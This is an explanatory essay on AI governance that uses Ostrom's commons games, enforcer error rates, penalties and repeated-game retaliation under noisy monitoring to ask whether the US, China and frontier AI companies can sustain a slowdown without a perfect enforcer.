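# Can cooperation among powerful actors be sustained in AI governance without a perfect enforcer?

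## The problem an enforcer is meant to solve

AI governance is the body of laws, treaties, standards and company commitments that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns cooperation between rivals. The states and companies with the most capable models might all be safer if they all slowed down or followed common safety rules. Yet each would gain by pressing on while the rest held back. Courts and regulators deal with such temptations inside a country, but no comparable body has authority over the United States or China.

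In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that the company, a leading AI developer, expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. President Trump, however, rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). Nobody can compel the strongest parties, so the question is whether restraint among them needs an enforcer and, if so, how good that enforcer must be. An enforcer here is whoever observes conduct under an agreement, judges it and punishes breaches, whether that is an outside authority or the parties themselves.

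### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists usually model this temptation as a prisoner's dilemma. Ostrom (1990), in *Reflections on the commons*, the opening chapter of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's book *Governing the Commons*, sets the game on a meadow. Two herders share grazing that can feed at most L animals well for a season. To cooperate is to graze L/2 animals each. To defect is to graze as many as one can sell at a profit, which is more than L/2. The herders' profits look like this, with A's number first in each cell:

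| | B restrains | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 10, 10 | −1, 11 |
| **A defects** | 11, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B restrains, A earns 10 by restraining and 11 by defecting. If B defects, A earns −1 by restraining and 0 by defecting. Defecting earns A one unit more whatever B does, so it is A's dominant strategy. B faces the same payoffs, so both defect and earn nothing, although each would have earned 10 if both had restrained.

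That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only their own choice. It is the only one in the table. At (10, 10), either herder could switch and get 11. In the two cells where only one herder restrains, that herder gets −1 and could switch to get 0. Talking beforehand does not help, because nothing in the game makes a promise binding. Even a herder who believes the other's promise to restrain would get 11 by not restraining, compared with 10 by restraining.

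The AI race is commonly described in the same way, with training runs in place of animals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* called it a prisoner's dilemma in July 2026, reporting on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement now signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies. The signatories wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Anthropic's conduct fits this pattern. It had pledged to hold back potentially dangerous AI, but in February 2026 it withdrew the pledge for cases where rivals were close to matching its capabilities, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic urges AI labs to pause development, warns of risks* (2026).

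Other conduct fits the herders' payoffs less well. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 for safety and security work, at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). A player with the herders' payoffs would not have paused. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued that restraint brings some private reward: recruits choose the more responsible company and tell its competitors why, and the competitors then copy the practice. That reward may outweigh a few weeks' delay or the expense of a safety test, but it would have to be very large to outweigh losing the race.

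Ostrom objected more generally that analysts borrow the game as a metaphor and then treat its constraints as fixed in the real setting. The prisoners in the original story cannot change the rules because they are in jail, but herders often can. The numbers in the herding example are also invented, and in AI the gain from cheating could be far more than one unit. Favaro and Clark called the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", because whoever continues while others pause could take the lead.

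### Playing more than once

The herders meet again next year, which can make restraint worthwhile even without an enforcer. Suppose each can see after every season what the other did, and each follows a harsh rule of restraining until the other defects and then defecting forever. A herder who keeps restraining earns 10 a season, while one who defects earns 11 once and 0 from then on.

To compare the two, game theorists use a discount factor, written δ, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a player values the next round relative to the present one. With δ = 0.9, a profit of 10 next season is worth 9 today. The factor can also absorb doubt about whether there will be a next season: a herder who values next year at 0.9 but sees only an even chance of still sharing the meadow has an effective δ of 0.45. Restraining for ever is then worth

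10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10 / (1 − δ),

against 11 for cheating. Restraint pays whenever δ is at least 1/11, or about 0.09. Even a very impatient herder clears that bar.

The required δ is low only because a lone defector gains so little. If it earned 50 instead of 11, δ would have to be at least 0.8, and if it earned 200, at least 0.95. Powerful actors racing for a decisive technology probably face temptations closer to these than to Ostrom's. The calculation also assumes that the herders don't know which season will be the last. If they do know, neither has anything to lose by cheating in that season, since no later one remains in which to be punished. The threat of future punishment then can't deter cheating in the season before either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier season, back to the first.

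When the future loss from defecting outweighs the immediate gain, the herders' agreement is self-enforcing. Each party keeps it without a court because doing so is in its interest, given how the other will respond. The threat of permanent defection is credible because once one herder carries it out, the other's best reply is to defect too. But mutual defection in every season is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, so patience makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it. Two herders who start out suspicious can stay at a payoff of zero indefinitely.

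### When assurance is enough

Some coordination problems contain no temptation to cheat. In the stag hunt, a story that goes back to Rousseau, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers half a stag to a hare, but might not cooperate for fear that the other will leave.

If a lone defector earns 8 instead of 11, Ostrom's meadow becomes a stag hunt. A's best reply to restraint is then restraint (10 against 8), and A's best reply to defection is still defection (0 against −1). Both (10, 10) and (0, 0) are Nash equilibria, so A's choice depends on what A expects B to do. If A puts the chance that B restrains at p, restraining is worth 10p − (1 − p) and defecting is worth 8p, so restraint is better once p passes one third. Decent evidence that B is holding back is therefore enough for A to restrain, without any threat from either side.

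Whether the AI powers are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma depends largely on what each actor thinks winning is worth. Anthropic's conditional offer fits a stag hunt, but its warning about quiet defection, a paragraph later, describes a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who expects a rushed superintelligence to escape its builders' control has little reason to want to build it first, so a lone lead looks like the payoff of 8. Someone who expects to manage the risk, and dreads a rival getting there first, sees the payoff of 11. Amodei wrote that pausing is infeasible and undesirable and that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a response on behalf of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and favoured pausing AI research and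 development as soon as possible while seeking a deal with China.

So the players may disagree about which game they are in, and none can be sure how the others see it. It is safer to plan for the prisoner's dilemma, because reassurance alone fails as soon as one party is tempted to defect. Penalties strong enough to deter that party do no harm in a stag hunt if they rarely fall on parties that cooperated.

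### Companies and states

The powerful actors are few. Among states, they are mainly the United States and China. Among companies, a reasonable list is the six whose leaders signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety in September 2026: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). Chinese developers also count, because their downloadable models are closing the gap.

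Cooperation should be easier in a small group. The economist Mancur Olson, whose *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) Ostrom discusses, expected self-interested individuals to neglect their common interest unless somebody coerced them or the group was quite small. He left the question open for groups of middling size, which he defined by how noticeable each member's actions are rather than by the number of members. A handful of giant companies and two governments is a small group in number, but whether their actions are noticeable is much less certain.

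Bharath Reddy, a researcher at India's Takshashila Institution, described the AI race as a collective action problem at two levels in The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems* (2026). Companies cannot slow down because of other companies, and countries cannot impose restraints because of other countries. The remedies available at each level are quite different.

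A company is subject to a state's authority. Congress can write a limit into law, inspectors can demand access, and a court can impose a fine that even a very rich firm has to pay. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) set out a three-step plan in September that relies on this difference between companies and states. Companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, with governments helping where such coordination raises legal problems. Coordination with authoritarian governments is a separate step, which Amodei qualified with "to the extent this is possible", citing the difficulty of verifying compliance.

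States have no such authority over them, and that also weakens the remedy for companies. A government that could restrain its own firms may decline to because it fears a rival state whose firms it cannot control. US officials and technology executives have repeatedly argued that any slowdown risks giving China a decisive edge, according to Geo News' *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026). Lifland also objects to a purely American slowdown, because the US lead over China is far shorter than the time he thinks safety work needs.

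### Knowing the game, seeing the moves, fearing the penalty

The calculations for the repeated game relied on the easily missed assumption that each herder sees what the other did last season. Discussions of enforcement often lump this together with other things as "information".

Complete information means that the players know the game, including the moves open to each of them and what every outcome is worth to each player. The two herders have complete information, but it doesn't help them. Perfect monitoring means that each player sees what the others did, while under imperfect monitoring they see only noisy signs of it. Certainty of punishment means that a penalty follows every breach.

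Any of these can be present without the others. Two companies might understand each other's finances and ambitions well but be unable to see inside each other's data centres. A state might count every chip a rival installs without knowing how much the rival would sacrifice to be first. Everyone might see a breach and nobody act on it. Ostrom opens her chapter with overfishing on the Georges Bank, off New England, where catches of cod, flounder and haddock had fallen to a quarter of their 1960s level. Members of Congress were proposing new laws, though the government had enforced existing ones only erratically.

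Ostrom describes information as "incomplete" when an agency cannot tell which herders are overgrazing. Most game theorists today would call this imperfect monitoring.

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, seeing A restrain does not by itself give B a reason to do the same, because B gets 11 by defecting and only 10 by restraining. Monitoring matters there because it can lead to consequences, such as a fine or the loss of next season's cooperation. In the stag hunt, seeing A restrain is enough to make B restrain too, because B gets 10 by restraining and only 8 by defecting.

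### What the job consists of

Many writers concluded from games like this one that only an outside power could save the meadow. Garrett Hardin, the ecologist who popularized the phrase "tragedy of the commons", called for a "Leviathan", Hobbes's name for an all-powerful sovereign. Ostrom replied that such advice tacitly assumes a perfect enforcer, one that detects and punishes every breach, never punishes the innocent and costs nothing. She also modeled what happens when the authority makes mistakes. An enforcer can be good at one task and bad at another, so it helps to separate the tasks before counting the mistakes.

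Somebody has to set a rule that others can check. On the meadow, this means knowing L and giving each herder a definite share of it. A promise to "slow down AI" includes no such number, and Favaro and Clark noted that a credible pause must specify what triggers it and what lifts it. OpenAI has suggested basing thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

The next task is to observe whether the actors comply. Herders who share a meadow watch each other with little extra effort and have good reason to report cheating. A distant agency has to hire monitors and make sure they do their work. AI is hard to monitor because, as Favaro and Clark put it, training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos.

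Judging means deciding whether the evidence shows that someone broke the rules. Ostrom's example is professional sport, where players who mean to follow the rules still break them by accident, and leagues employ officials to enforce them. An AI agreement would need somebody to decide whether an odd pattern of electricity use came from a secret training run or an ordinary commercial workload.

Punishment deters cheating only if the penalty outweighs the gain and somebody is able and willing to impose it. A fine that would ruin a herder might be too small to deter a superpower.

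Finally, the parties have to accept the enforcer and pay for it. Ostrom sketched a game in which the herders write their own contract and hire someone to enforce it. The contract binds them only if both agree, so neither can impose an unequal split of the grazing or the costs. Both will sign as long as each one's share of the enforcer's fee stays below 10, the difference between what each gets from mutual restraint and from mutual defection. If the talks fail, each still gets zero and is no worse off. The parties can also monitor each other and pay an arbitrator only to settle disputes. But the sketch assumes that the hired enforcer never fails to enforce. Two herders can rely on a court for that, but the United States and China would be hiring an enforcer weaker than themselves and would have to do any serious punishing on their own.

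## How accurate an outside enforcer has to be

The argument for an all-powerful enforcer is much older than game theory. In *Leviathan* (1651), the philosopher Thomas Hobbes reasoned that promises between people with no common ruler are worth little, because whoever keeps a promise first has no assurance that the other will follow. "Covenants, without the sword, are but words," he wrote. His remedy was a sovereign strong enough to leave people worse off for breaking a promise than for keeping it. Hardin applied this reasoning to the environment when he called for a Leviathan. Ostrom's *Reflections on the commons* quotes him as wanting change imposed with "whatever force may be required to make the change stick". The economist Robert Heilbroner thought that "iron governments", perhaps military ones, would be necessary.

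The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its most demanding form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagined a future invention that lets a small group, or even one person, devastate civilization. The threat of prison deters most people, but a single undeterred person would be enough to cause the disaster. Bostrom argued that a world with such an invention would need policing good enough to stop the act before it succeeded, and global governance strong enough to bind every state. In one arrangement he considered, everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, software screens the recordings, and officers follow up anything suspicious. He treated this as an option to weigh against dangers such as despotism and did not simply recommend it.

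Bostrom's surveillance is meant to interrupt breaches, whereas Hobbes's sovereign mostly deters them. An enforcer that relies on deterrence can miss some breaches and still succeed, as long as cheaters lose more on average than they gain. For the two herders, Ostrom calculated how many breaches the enforcer can miss.

### Fining the herders

On the meadow, a herder earns one unit more by defecting than by restraining, whatever the other does. Ostrom adds a central authority that fines a herder 2 units whenever it judges that herder to be defecting. In her Game 2 the authority is a perfect enforcer. In Game 4 it judges correctly only 70% of the time. The payoffs, with A's first, are:

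| | Perfect authority (Game 2) | Authority right 70% of the time (Game 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 10, 10 | 9.4, 9.4 |
| A restrains, B defects | −1, 9 | −1.6, 9.6 |
| Both defect | −2, −2 | −1.4, −1.4 |

Under the perfect authority, if A restrains, B earns 10 by restraining and 9 by defecting. If A defects, B gets −1 by restraining and −2 by defecting. Restraint is now the dominant strategy, so both herders restrain, each earns 10, and the authority never collects a fine.

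Ostrom kept the assumption that the authority knows exactly how many animals the meadow can feed, but let it make mistakes about what the herders do. In Game 3, the general version, the authority punishes a herder who defects with probability y (the detection rate) and a herder who restrains with probability x (the false-alarm rate). The expected fine is therefore 2x for restraining and 2y for defecting.

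Game 4 sets the chance of being fined at 0.7 for a herder who defects (y) and 0.3 for one who restrains (x). The expected fine is 1.4 for defecting and 0.6 for restraining. If the other herder restrains, restraint is worth 10 − 0.6 = 9.4 and defection is worth 11 − 1.4 = 9.6. If the other defects, restraint is worth −1.6 and defection −1.4. Defecting is better by 0.2 either way, so both herders defect. Each ends with −1.4, compared with zero if there were no authority, because they still overgraze the meadow and are usually fined for it.

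Ostrom calculated that the authority has to be right more than 75% of the time to avoid this outcome. That is far short of perfect accuracy, but well above what many real inspectorates could guarantee. The threshold depends on the size of the fine, which she set at 2.

### Trading accuracy against punishment

Let g be the gain from defecting and F the penalty. Defecting raises the chance of punishment from x to y, so it adds (y − x)F to the expected penalty. Restraint pays when

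(y − x)F > g.

With g = 1 and F = 2, the detection rate must exceed the false-alarm rate by more than 0.5. Ostrom (1990) stated the same condition in *Governing the Commons* as a limit on mistakes, with the rates of missed defectors and wrongful punishments adding up to less than 0.5. She credited the analysis to the game theorist Franz Weissing.

The 75% threshold applies only if the two kinds of mistake are equally common. An authority that never punishes an innocent herder needs to catch only slightly more than half of the defectors. One that catches every defector could wrongly fine almost half of the honest herders and still deter cheating. But an authority that fines herders at random, so that y equals x, deters nobody, however large the fines, because cooperating doesn't reduce a herder's risk of being fined.

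When the two error rates are equal, let a stand for the accuracy. Then y = a and x = 1 − a, so the condition becomes (2a − 1)F > g, or

a > (1 + g/F) / 2.

For a gain of 1, the authority has to do better than the following:

| Penalty F | Accuracy, if both errors are equally common | Detection rate, if there are no false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 | no accuracy is enough | no detection rate is enough |
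| 1.05 | about 98% | about 95% |
| 2 | 75% | 50% |
| 5 | 60% | 20% |
| 20 | 52.5% | 5% |

These percentages depend only on the ratio of gain to penalty, so multiplying both by a hundred would not change them.

Ostrom's 70%-accurate authority fails because its fine is too low for its accuracy. If the fine were 3 instead of 2, a herder whose neighbour restrains would earn 10 − 0.9 = 9.1 by restraining and 11 − 2.1 = 8.9 by defecting. Both herders would then restrain, even though the authority would be no more accurate.

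An agreement can therefore offset poor information with heavier penalties, or light penalties with better information, but only within limits. If the penalty is smaller than the gain from a violation, the violator still profits even when punishment is certain, so more cameras and inspectors can't remove the incentive.

This result is a problem for AI agreements between superpowers. A government that expects cheating to give it a decisive lead will put the gain, g, very high. The penalty, F, tends to be low, because a superpower can refuse to pay a fine and retaliate against whoever imposes a sanction. If the worst penalty that others can inflict is barely larger than the gain, the enforcer has to be nearly always right. The call for a near-omniscient enforcer makes most sense in that case, because accuracy has to make up for weak penalties. If the penalty is smaller than the gain, even perfect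 surveillance won't deter cheating. Hobbes saw part of the difficulty when he noted that kings have no common power above them and stand towards one another like armed gladiators.

A domestic regulator that can take away a company's licence or close a market to it may threaten a loss many times the gain from a breach. If the threat is believable and false alarms are rare, catching one breach in five could be enough to deter breaches.

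### What honest members pay

Deterrence depends on the difference between y and x, but whether anyone wants to live under the authority depends on x alone, because the authority sometimes fines honest members by mistake. A herder who restrains loses xF on average to these fines, so the arrangement beats having no authority only if 10 − xF is above zero. This is the participation condition for the meadow, which says that each herder must earn more as an honest member than by staying outside.

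This makes heavy fines less attractive. If the authority is only just accurate enough to deter overgrazing, an honest herder loses an average of (F − 1)/2 per season to wrongful fines. With a fine of 2, the herder loses 0.5 and keeps 9.5. With a fine of 20, the herder loses 9.5 and keeps 0.5, and with a fine of 21 nothing is left. If the fine is above 21, an authority that is just accurate enough to deter still stops all overgrazing, but it leaves the herders worse off than they would be with no authority.

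Heavy fines also make small errors of judgement more dangerous. If the fine is 20 and the authority is right 53% of the time, that is just enough to deter defection, and each herder earns 0.6 on average. At 52%, both herders defect and each loses 10.4 on average. In practice, nobody could confidently measure a difference of one percentage point. A more accurate authority has a much larger margin for error. At 90%, it could fine 30 and still leave honest herders with 7.

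Ostrom's game treats the fines as money lost to the herders. If the authority split the fines equally between them, two honest herders would on average get back all they had wrongly paid. But each herder would then recover half of any fine he paid, so the deterrent would halve. Some penalties also can't be refunded, such as a company's wrongful exclusion from a market for six months.

A 2026 model by a writer with no formal training in game theory applies both conditions to an AI developer deciding whether to join an agreement. Its numbers are illustrative. Membership is worth 0.48 to the developer, and following the rules lowers its payoff by 0.20. Secretly breaking them adds 0.35, minus 0.10 for hiding it, and avoids the 0.20 loss from compliance, for a total gain of 0.45. The developer has a 50% chance of being sanctioned if it cheats and a 6% chance if it complies.

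The fine then has a minimum and a maximum. To deter cheating, it must exceed 0.45 / (0.50 − 0.06), or about 1.02. It must also be below (0.48 − 0.20) / 0.06, or about 4.67, or an honest developer would prefer to stay out. Better detection lowers the minimum. Fewer false alarms also lower the minimum, and they raise the maximum.

The range can also disappear if the agreement covers too little of the world's leading AI capacity. In the model, membership becomes more valuable as coverage grows, and the figures above assume 60% coverage. At 30%, membership is worth only 0.24 and the ceiling drops to about 0.67, below the floor. No fine would then both deter cheating and attract honest members, so the agreement would need another incentive to join. Nobody knows the real values for any AI developer, so these numbers can't be used to set a fine, but the example illustrates how an agreement with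 decent inspectors could fail because too few developers had joined.

### Letting the parties choose the enforcer

Ostrom's alternative, Game 5, is a contract that the herders write themselves and pay somebody to enforce. Both herders must sign it, so either can turn down a bad authority, and neither would sign a contract with a payoff of −1.4.

Ostrom also expected the herders to know better than an agency how many animals the meadow can support, because they use it year after year. They could invite several arbitrators to compete for the job and pick the cheapest.

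But the unfailing enforcer of Game 5 is as idealized as the one in Game 2. Ostrom acknowledged that the herders' monitoring may break down, or that the enforcer may promise to act and later prove unable to. Suppose the hired enforcer makes the same mistakes as the authority in Game 3, and let e be each herder's share of its fee. An honest herder then earns 10 − xF − e, and the contract still has to satisfy (y − x)F > g. Choosing the enforcer lets the herders set a sensible fine and reject a bad contract, but it doesn't improve the enforcer's evidence. If they can't find an enforcer who is good enough, they earn zero again.

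### Enforcement in villages

The models don't show whether real groups can monitor and punish their own members. Ostrom collected cases of groups that did, some of which lasted for centuries.

In the early 1970s, about 100 fishers at Alanya, on the Turkish coast, were fighting over the best spots. Over more than ten years of trial and error, members of the local cooperative worked out a rotation. Each September the fishers draw lots for named sites. Every boat moves one site east each day until January, then one site west each day, so everyone gets an equal chance at the migrating fish. Anyone who sneaks to a good site finds its rightful user already there or about to arrive. The person a breach would hurt is also the one best placed to see it, so detection is almost certain and takes almost no effort. The fishers have settled the few infractions at the local coffeehouse.

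The best numbers come from Castellón, in eastern Spain, where farmers took turns drawing water from shared canals. Books of fines survive for two years, listing 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Guards started about two thirds of the cases that led to these fines, and farmers started the rest. Roughly 1,000 irrigators each had about 25 chances a year to take water out of turn, or some 25,000 chances in all. Ostrom counted about 200 recorded thefts, a rate of 0.8%. She allowed that the guards had missed some, and argued that even four times that rate would be remarkably low. But nobody knows what share of thefts the guards missed, and if they noticed only one in twenty, the true rate was 16%.

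The fines were a few pennies at most, though the rules allowed much larger ones. In a dry month, the stolen water must often have been worth more. If F in the formula is the fine alone, theft should have been widespread.

Part of the explanation is that a farmer whom the guards caught was not only fined but also humiliated in front of people he would deal with for the rest of his life. The historian Thomas Glick, who studied the fine books, thought the fines were low so that a farmer who badly needed water could take it and pay, while serious cheating, or defying the guard, led to the king's court.

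Three Japanese villages studied by the political scientist Margaret McKean used a steeper scale of penalties. Most villages hired "detectives" to patrol the common land on horseback, who might demand cash and sake for a small offence. The offender also lost the harvest and had to pay the village to get tools and horses back. The most severe penalties were ostracism and banishment. Thirty people, including heads of leading households, once cut poles before the official opening day because they believed the headman had set the date too late for their crops. After a detective caught them, they made a donation to the village school.

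Graduated penalties like these make good use of poor evidence. Suppose an authority finds cheats guilty 70% of the time and honest herders guilty 30% of the time, as in Ostrom's example, and saves its heavy penalty for anyone it finds guilty three seasons in a row. If its mistakes are independent from season to season, a persistent cheat has a 34% chance of receiving the heavy penalty after three seasons, and an honest herder has a chance of less than 3%. The drawback is that the cheat gets three seasons of extra grazing first. Villages could usually tolerate that kind of delay, because one stolen turn of water seldom ruined anyone.

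Monitoring also reassured people who already wanted to comply. Ostrom borrowed the term "quasi-voluntary compliance" from the political scientist Margaret Levi, who used it for taxpayers who pay willingly as long as they believe others are paying too. Such people need some coercion, mostly to convince them that they aren't the only ones obeying. Someone who patrols a canal and finds no theft learns that it is safe to keep following the rules. These users behave more like the stag hunters than like players in a prisoner's dilemma, which may be another reason such small fines were enough.

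Villagers in Shiwa, Japan, watched one another much more closely when the gain from cheating jumped. During a severe drought, breaking a dike at night could save one farmer's crop and do great harm to others. Even the guards were tempted, so all the adult men patrolled the dikes together every night until the emergency was over. None of Ostrom's cases comes closer to total surveillance, and the farmers did it themselves, for a short time and within a small area.

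Outside authorities have often done worse. In Thailand, Niger, Nepal and India, governments nationalized forests that villages had managed, then hired too few foresters to enforce the new rules and paid them so little that bribes became a normal part of their income. Forests that had limited access became open to anyone, much as in Game 4. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom 1998) compares more than 100 irrigation systems in Nepal. Farmers with canals of mud, rock and timber grew significantly more than farmers served by concrete and iron works that national agencies ran. These cases show that a central enforcer can be worse than the local arrangement it replaces, but not that local arrangements usually succeed. Ostrom's book includes several that failed.

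### Covenants and swords in the laboratory

Communication, reputation and punishment occur together in the field, so Ostrom and her colleagues built a commons in the laboratory. Each round, participants divided tokens between a shared resource and a safe alternative with a fixed return. Past a certain point, the more the group put into the shared resource, the less it yielded. In the baseline version, participants could not communicate or punish one another. Ostrom reported that groups whose members had 10 tokens each earned 37% of the maximum available, while groups with 25 tokens each, who had more power to overuse the resource, earned −3%, a small net loss.

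Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, then tested Hobbes's claim. Some groups could talk, either once or repeatedly, but could not enforce what they agreed. Others could punish one another repeatedly but had not talked. A third set talked once and could then punish one another in the rounds that followed. None of the groups had an outside enforcer. The authors concluded that self-governance is possible, and Ostrom later used the laboratory findings to argue against the assumption that people sharing a resource will cooperate only under outside coercion.

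It is less clear how much punishment contributes. Cason and Gangadharan (2016), in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, ran a similar comparison and found that letting participants punish one another did not raise cooperation or the yield, whether or not they could also talk. Non-binding agreements worked significantly better. Other experiments have found that punishment and communication work better together than either does alone, so the effect of punishment probably depends on the payoffs. All of these experiments are evidence against the idea that agreements are worthless without a sovereign to enforce them. However, participants had only modest earnings at stake over a few rounds, and breaking a promise could not give anyone an advantage large enough to end the game in their favour.

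### How far villages resemble rival states

The leading AI powers resemble the irrigators in several ways. They are few, they expect to keep dealing with each other, and no ruler supervises them from day to day. Their engineers know better than any outside agency what a suspicious training run would look like. Each side's restraint also depends on the other's.

Ostrom set out the limits of her cases in *An institutional approach to the study of self-organization and self-governance*, the second chapter of her book. She studied small-scale resources whose users had no power in the wider market and little effect on anyone living elsewhere. Frontier AI companies fit neither description. She also contrasted local fishers, who hope their grandchildren will fish the same waters, with the crews of large trawlers, who can move along the coast when the fish run out. A company or government that expects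 a decisive lead is more like the trawler crews, since it may not need its rivals' cooperation afterwards. Shared norms make enforcement easier, but Ostrom warned that even strongly committed people break them when the benefit is high enough.

Every term in the formula favoured cooperation in the villages. Neighbours could see most breaches, so y was high. Stealing one turn of water gained little, so g was small. The penalty could rise from a few pennies to banishment, which was close to ruin for a farming household. All three conditions are worse for secret AI development, which is harder to see, could be worth far more, and might be carried out by a superpower that nobody can banish.

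The villages also had some support from the state. The king's court backed Castellón's irrigators. Alanya's fishers give their signed list of fishing sites to the mayor and the local gendarmes each year, and their cooperative has authority over local arrangements under national law. An agreement between the United States and China would have no such backing.

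## Cooperation enforced by the parties themselves when they see each other poorly

Rival states can still punish each other without a court, most simply by ending their own restraint. Nobody has to collect this penalty, and the cheat can't refuse it. The threat is serious on the meadow. If the herders see everything, answer one breach by defecting forever, and have a discount factor δ of 0.9, a cheat gains 1 unit now and loses future cooperation worth 90. Because the loss is so much larger than the gain, a δ of only 1/11 was enough to sustain restraint.

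In what game theorists call a trigger strategy, a player cooperates until some agreed event happens, and then retaliates. The calculation is harder if the event is only an unreliable sign of cheating.

### The folk theorem

The general result about repeated play is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it in the 1950s, before anyone had published it. An equilibrium of the repeated game can sustain any average payoffs the players could jointly produce, provided that each player gets more than the others could hold them down to, and that the players see each other's moves and are patient enough.

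Either herder can always get at least 0 by defecting, so any feasible pair of payoffs above 0 qualifies. That includes 10 each, but also a bad deal in which B restrains every season while A defects in nine seasons out of eleven, so that A averages 10.8 and B averages 1. A patient B would accept this if the alternative were mutual defection, which gives both 0.

So the theorem doesn't guarantee a fair agreement, or any agreement at all. Constant mutual defection remains an equilibrium, which is why Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber pointed out in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012) that folk theorems don't predict that people will cooperate. A treaty that no court enforces may still be useful, because each party then knows what conduct the other expects and what counts as a breach.

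### Retaliating on an unreliable alarm

Now suppose the herders can't see each other's animals, and learn their own profits too late to infer anything from them. Their only information comes from an unreliable public alarm at the end of each season. If one of them defected, the alarm sounds with probability p = 0.5 (the detection rate), so it misses half of all breaches. If both showed restraint, it still sounds with probability q = 0.1 (the false-alarm rate).

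Suppose both herders restrain until the alarm sounds and then defect forever. Let V be the value of this agreement to each of them at the start of a season. They earn 10 now, and with probability 0.9 no false alarm sounds and they are in the same position next season:

V = 10 + 0.9 × 0.9 × V, so V = 10 / 0.19 ≈ 52.6.

A herder who defects once earns 11 now, but the agreement then survives with a probability of only 0.5, so defecting is worth 11 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 52.6, or about 34.7. Restraint is worth 52.6, so the agreement is self-enforcing even with an unreliable alarm.

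However, false alarms destroy almost half of the agreement's value, which was 100 with perfect monitoring, even though nobody ever cheats. The chance that a false alarm has ended cooperation passes one half in the seventh season.

Permanent retaliation is far more than the herders need to deter a gain of 1. Suppose instead that they both defect for one season after an alarm, ignore any alarm during that season, and then go back to restraining. Now

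V = 10 + 0.9 × (0.9V + 0.1 × 0.9V), so V = 10 / 0.109 ≈ 91.7.

Defecting once is worth about 89.4, so restraint is still the better choice, and the herders keep most of the value of cooperation. The shorter retaliation is as credible as the permanent kind, since defecting is still the best reply to defection.

An outside authority with the same information and a fine of 2 would fail to deter defection. Its detection rate exceeds its false-alarm rate by only 0.4, so defecting adds 0.8 to a herder's expected fine but 1 to the herder's profit. The herders succeed with the same evidence because their penalty is larger. Each of them loses about 8.3 in today's units when cooperation stops for a season, and 0.4 × 8.3 is 3.3, which is more than 1. The same condition applies in both cases, (y − x)F > g, but here the penalty F is the value of the lost cooperation.

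If the gain from defecting is larger, the herders have to retaliate for longer:

| Seasons of retaliation after an alarm | Value of the agreement | Largest gain that it deters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.7 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 85.4 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 73.1 | 10.8 |
| 10 | 63.0 | 14.8 |
| Forever | 52.6 | 18.9 |

With perfect monitoring, the threat of permanent retaliation deters the herders from cheating for any gain up to 90. With the noisy alarm, the limit is about 19. Very poor evidence is therefore enough to sustain cooperation when the gain from cheating is 1, but a gain of 30 requires better monitoring.

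More patience helps less than one might hope. In general, permanent retaliation deters a gain g as long as

g ≤ 10δ(p − q) / (1 − δ(1 − q)).

As δ approaches 1, the right-hand side approaches 40 for this alarm. Even herders who cared about the distant future as much as the present couldn't deter a gain of 50 this way, because false alarms would end the agreement too soon for the risk of losing it to outweigh that gain. Under perfect monitoring there is no such ceiling.

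Cooperation is much harder to sustain when the parties are less patient. If there is also a one in five chance each season that the meadow is sold, the effective δ falls to 0.72, and the largest gain the noisy alarm can deter falls from 19 to about 8. Governments that expect the AI race to end in a few years are in a similar position, and if a single breach could end the race, there might be no later round in which to retaliate.

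For parties who rely on retaliation, avoiding false accusations can be worth as much as finding hidden data centres. Raising the detection rate from 50% to 90% would lift the limit from 19 to about 38. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 2% would lift it from 19 to about 37, and would also raise the value of the agreement from 52.6 to 84.7, because fewer false alarms would interrupt it.

### Price wars that nobody caused

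Economists developed this theory mainly to understand cartels, which can't ask a court to enforce an illegal agreement. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled firms that agree to limit output but see only the market price. A low price could mean that a firm produced too much or that demand was weak. In their equilibrium, the firms hold output down until the price drops below a threshold, then compete for a fixed number of periods before cooperating again.

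No firm cheats in this equilibrium, so every price war follows a fall in demand. The firms can work this out, but they still have to fight a price war, because if they let a low price go unpunished, the next one would be caused by a firm cheating.

The same is true of the herders. Awkwardly, when any such agreement works as intended, all of its punishments fall on the innocent. Real parties would be less sure of each other than the players in the model. Someone who put the chance of cheating in any season at 5% would raise it to about 21% after hearing the alarm, so the alarm would still be much more likely to be false than true. A government would have to tell its public that it was suspending a valuable agreement over a breach that probably never happened. The best defence is that the parties accept the loss from mistaken punishments in advance, and that it can be small if retaliation is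 short. In the herders' case it is 8.3 out of 100.

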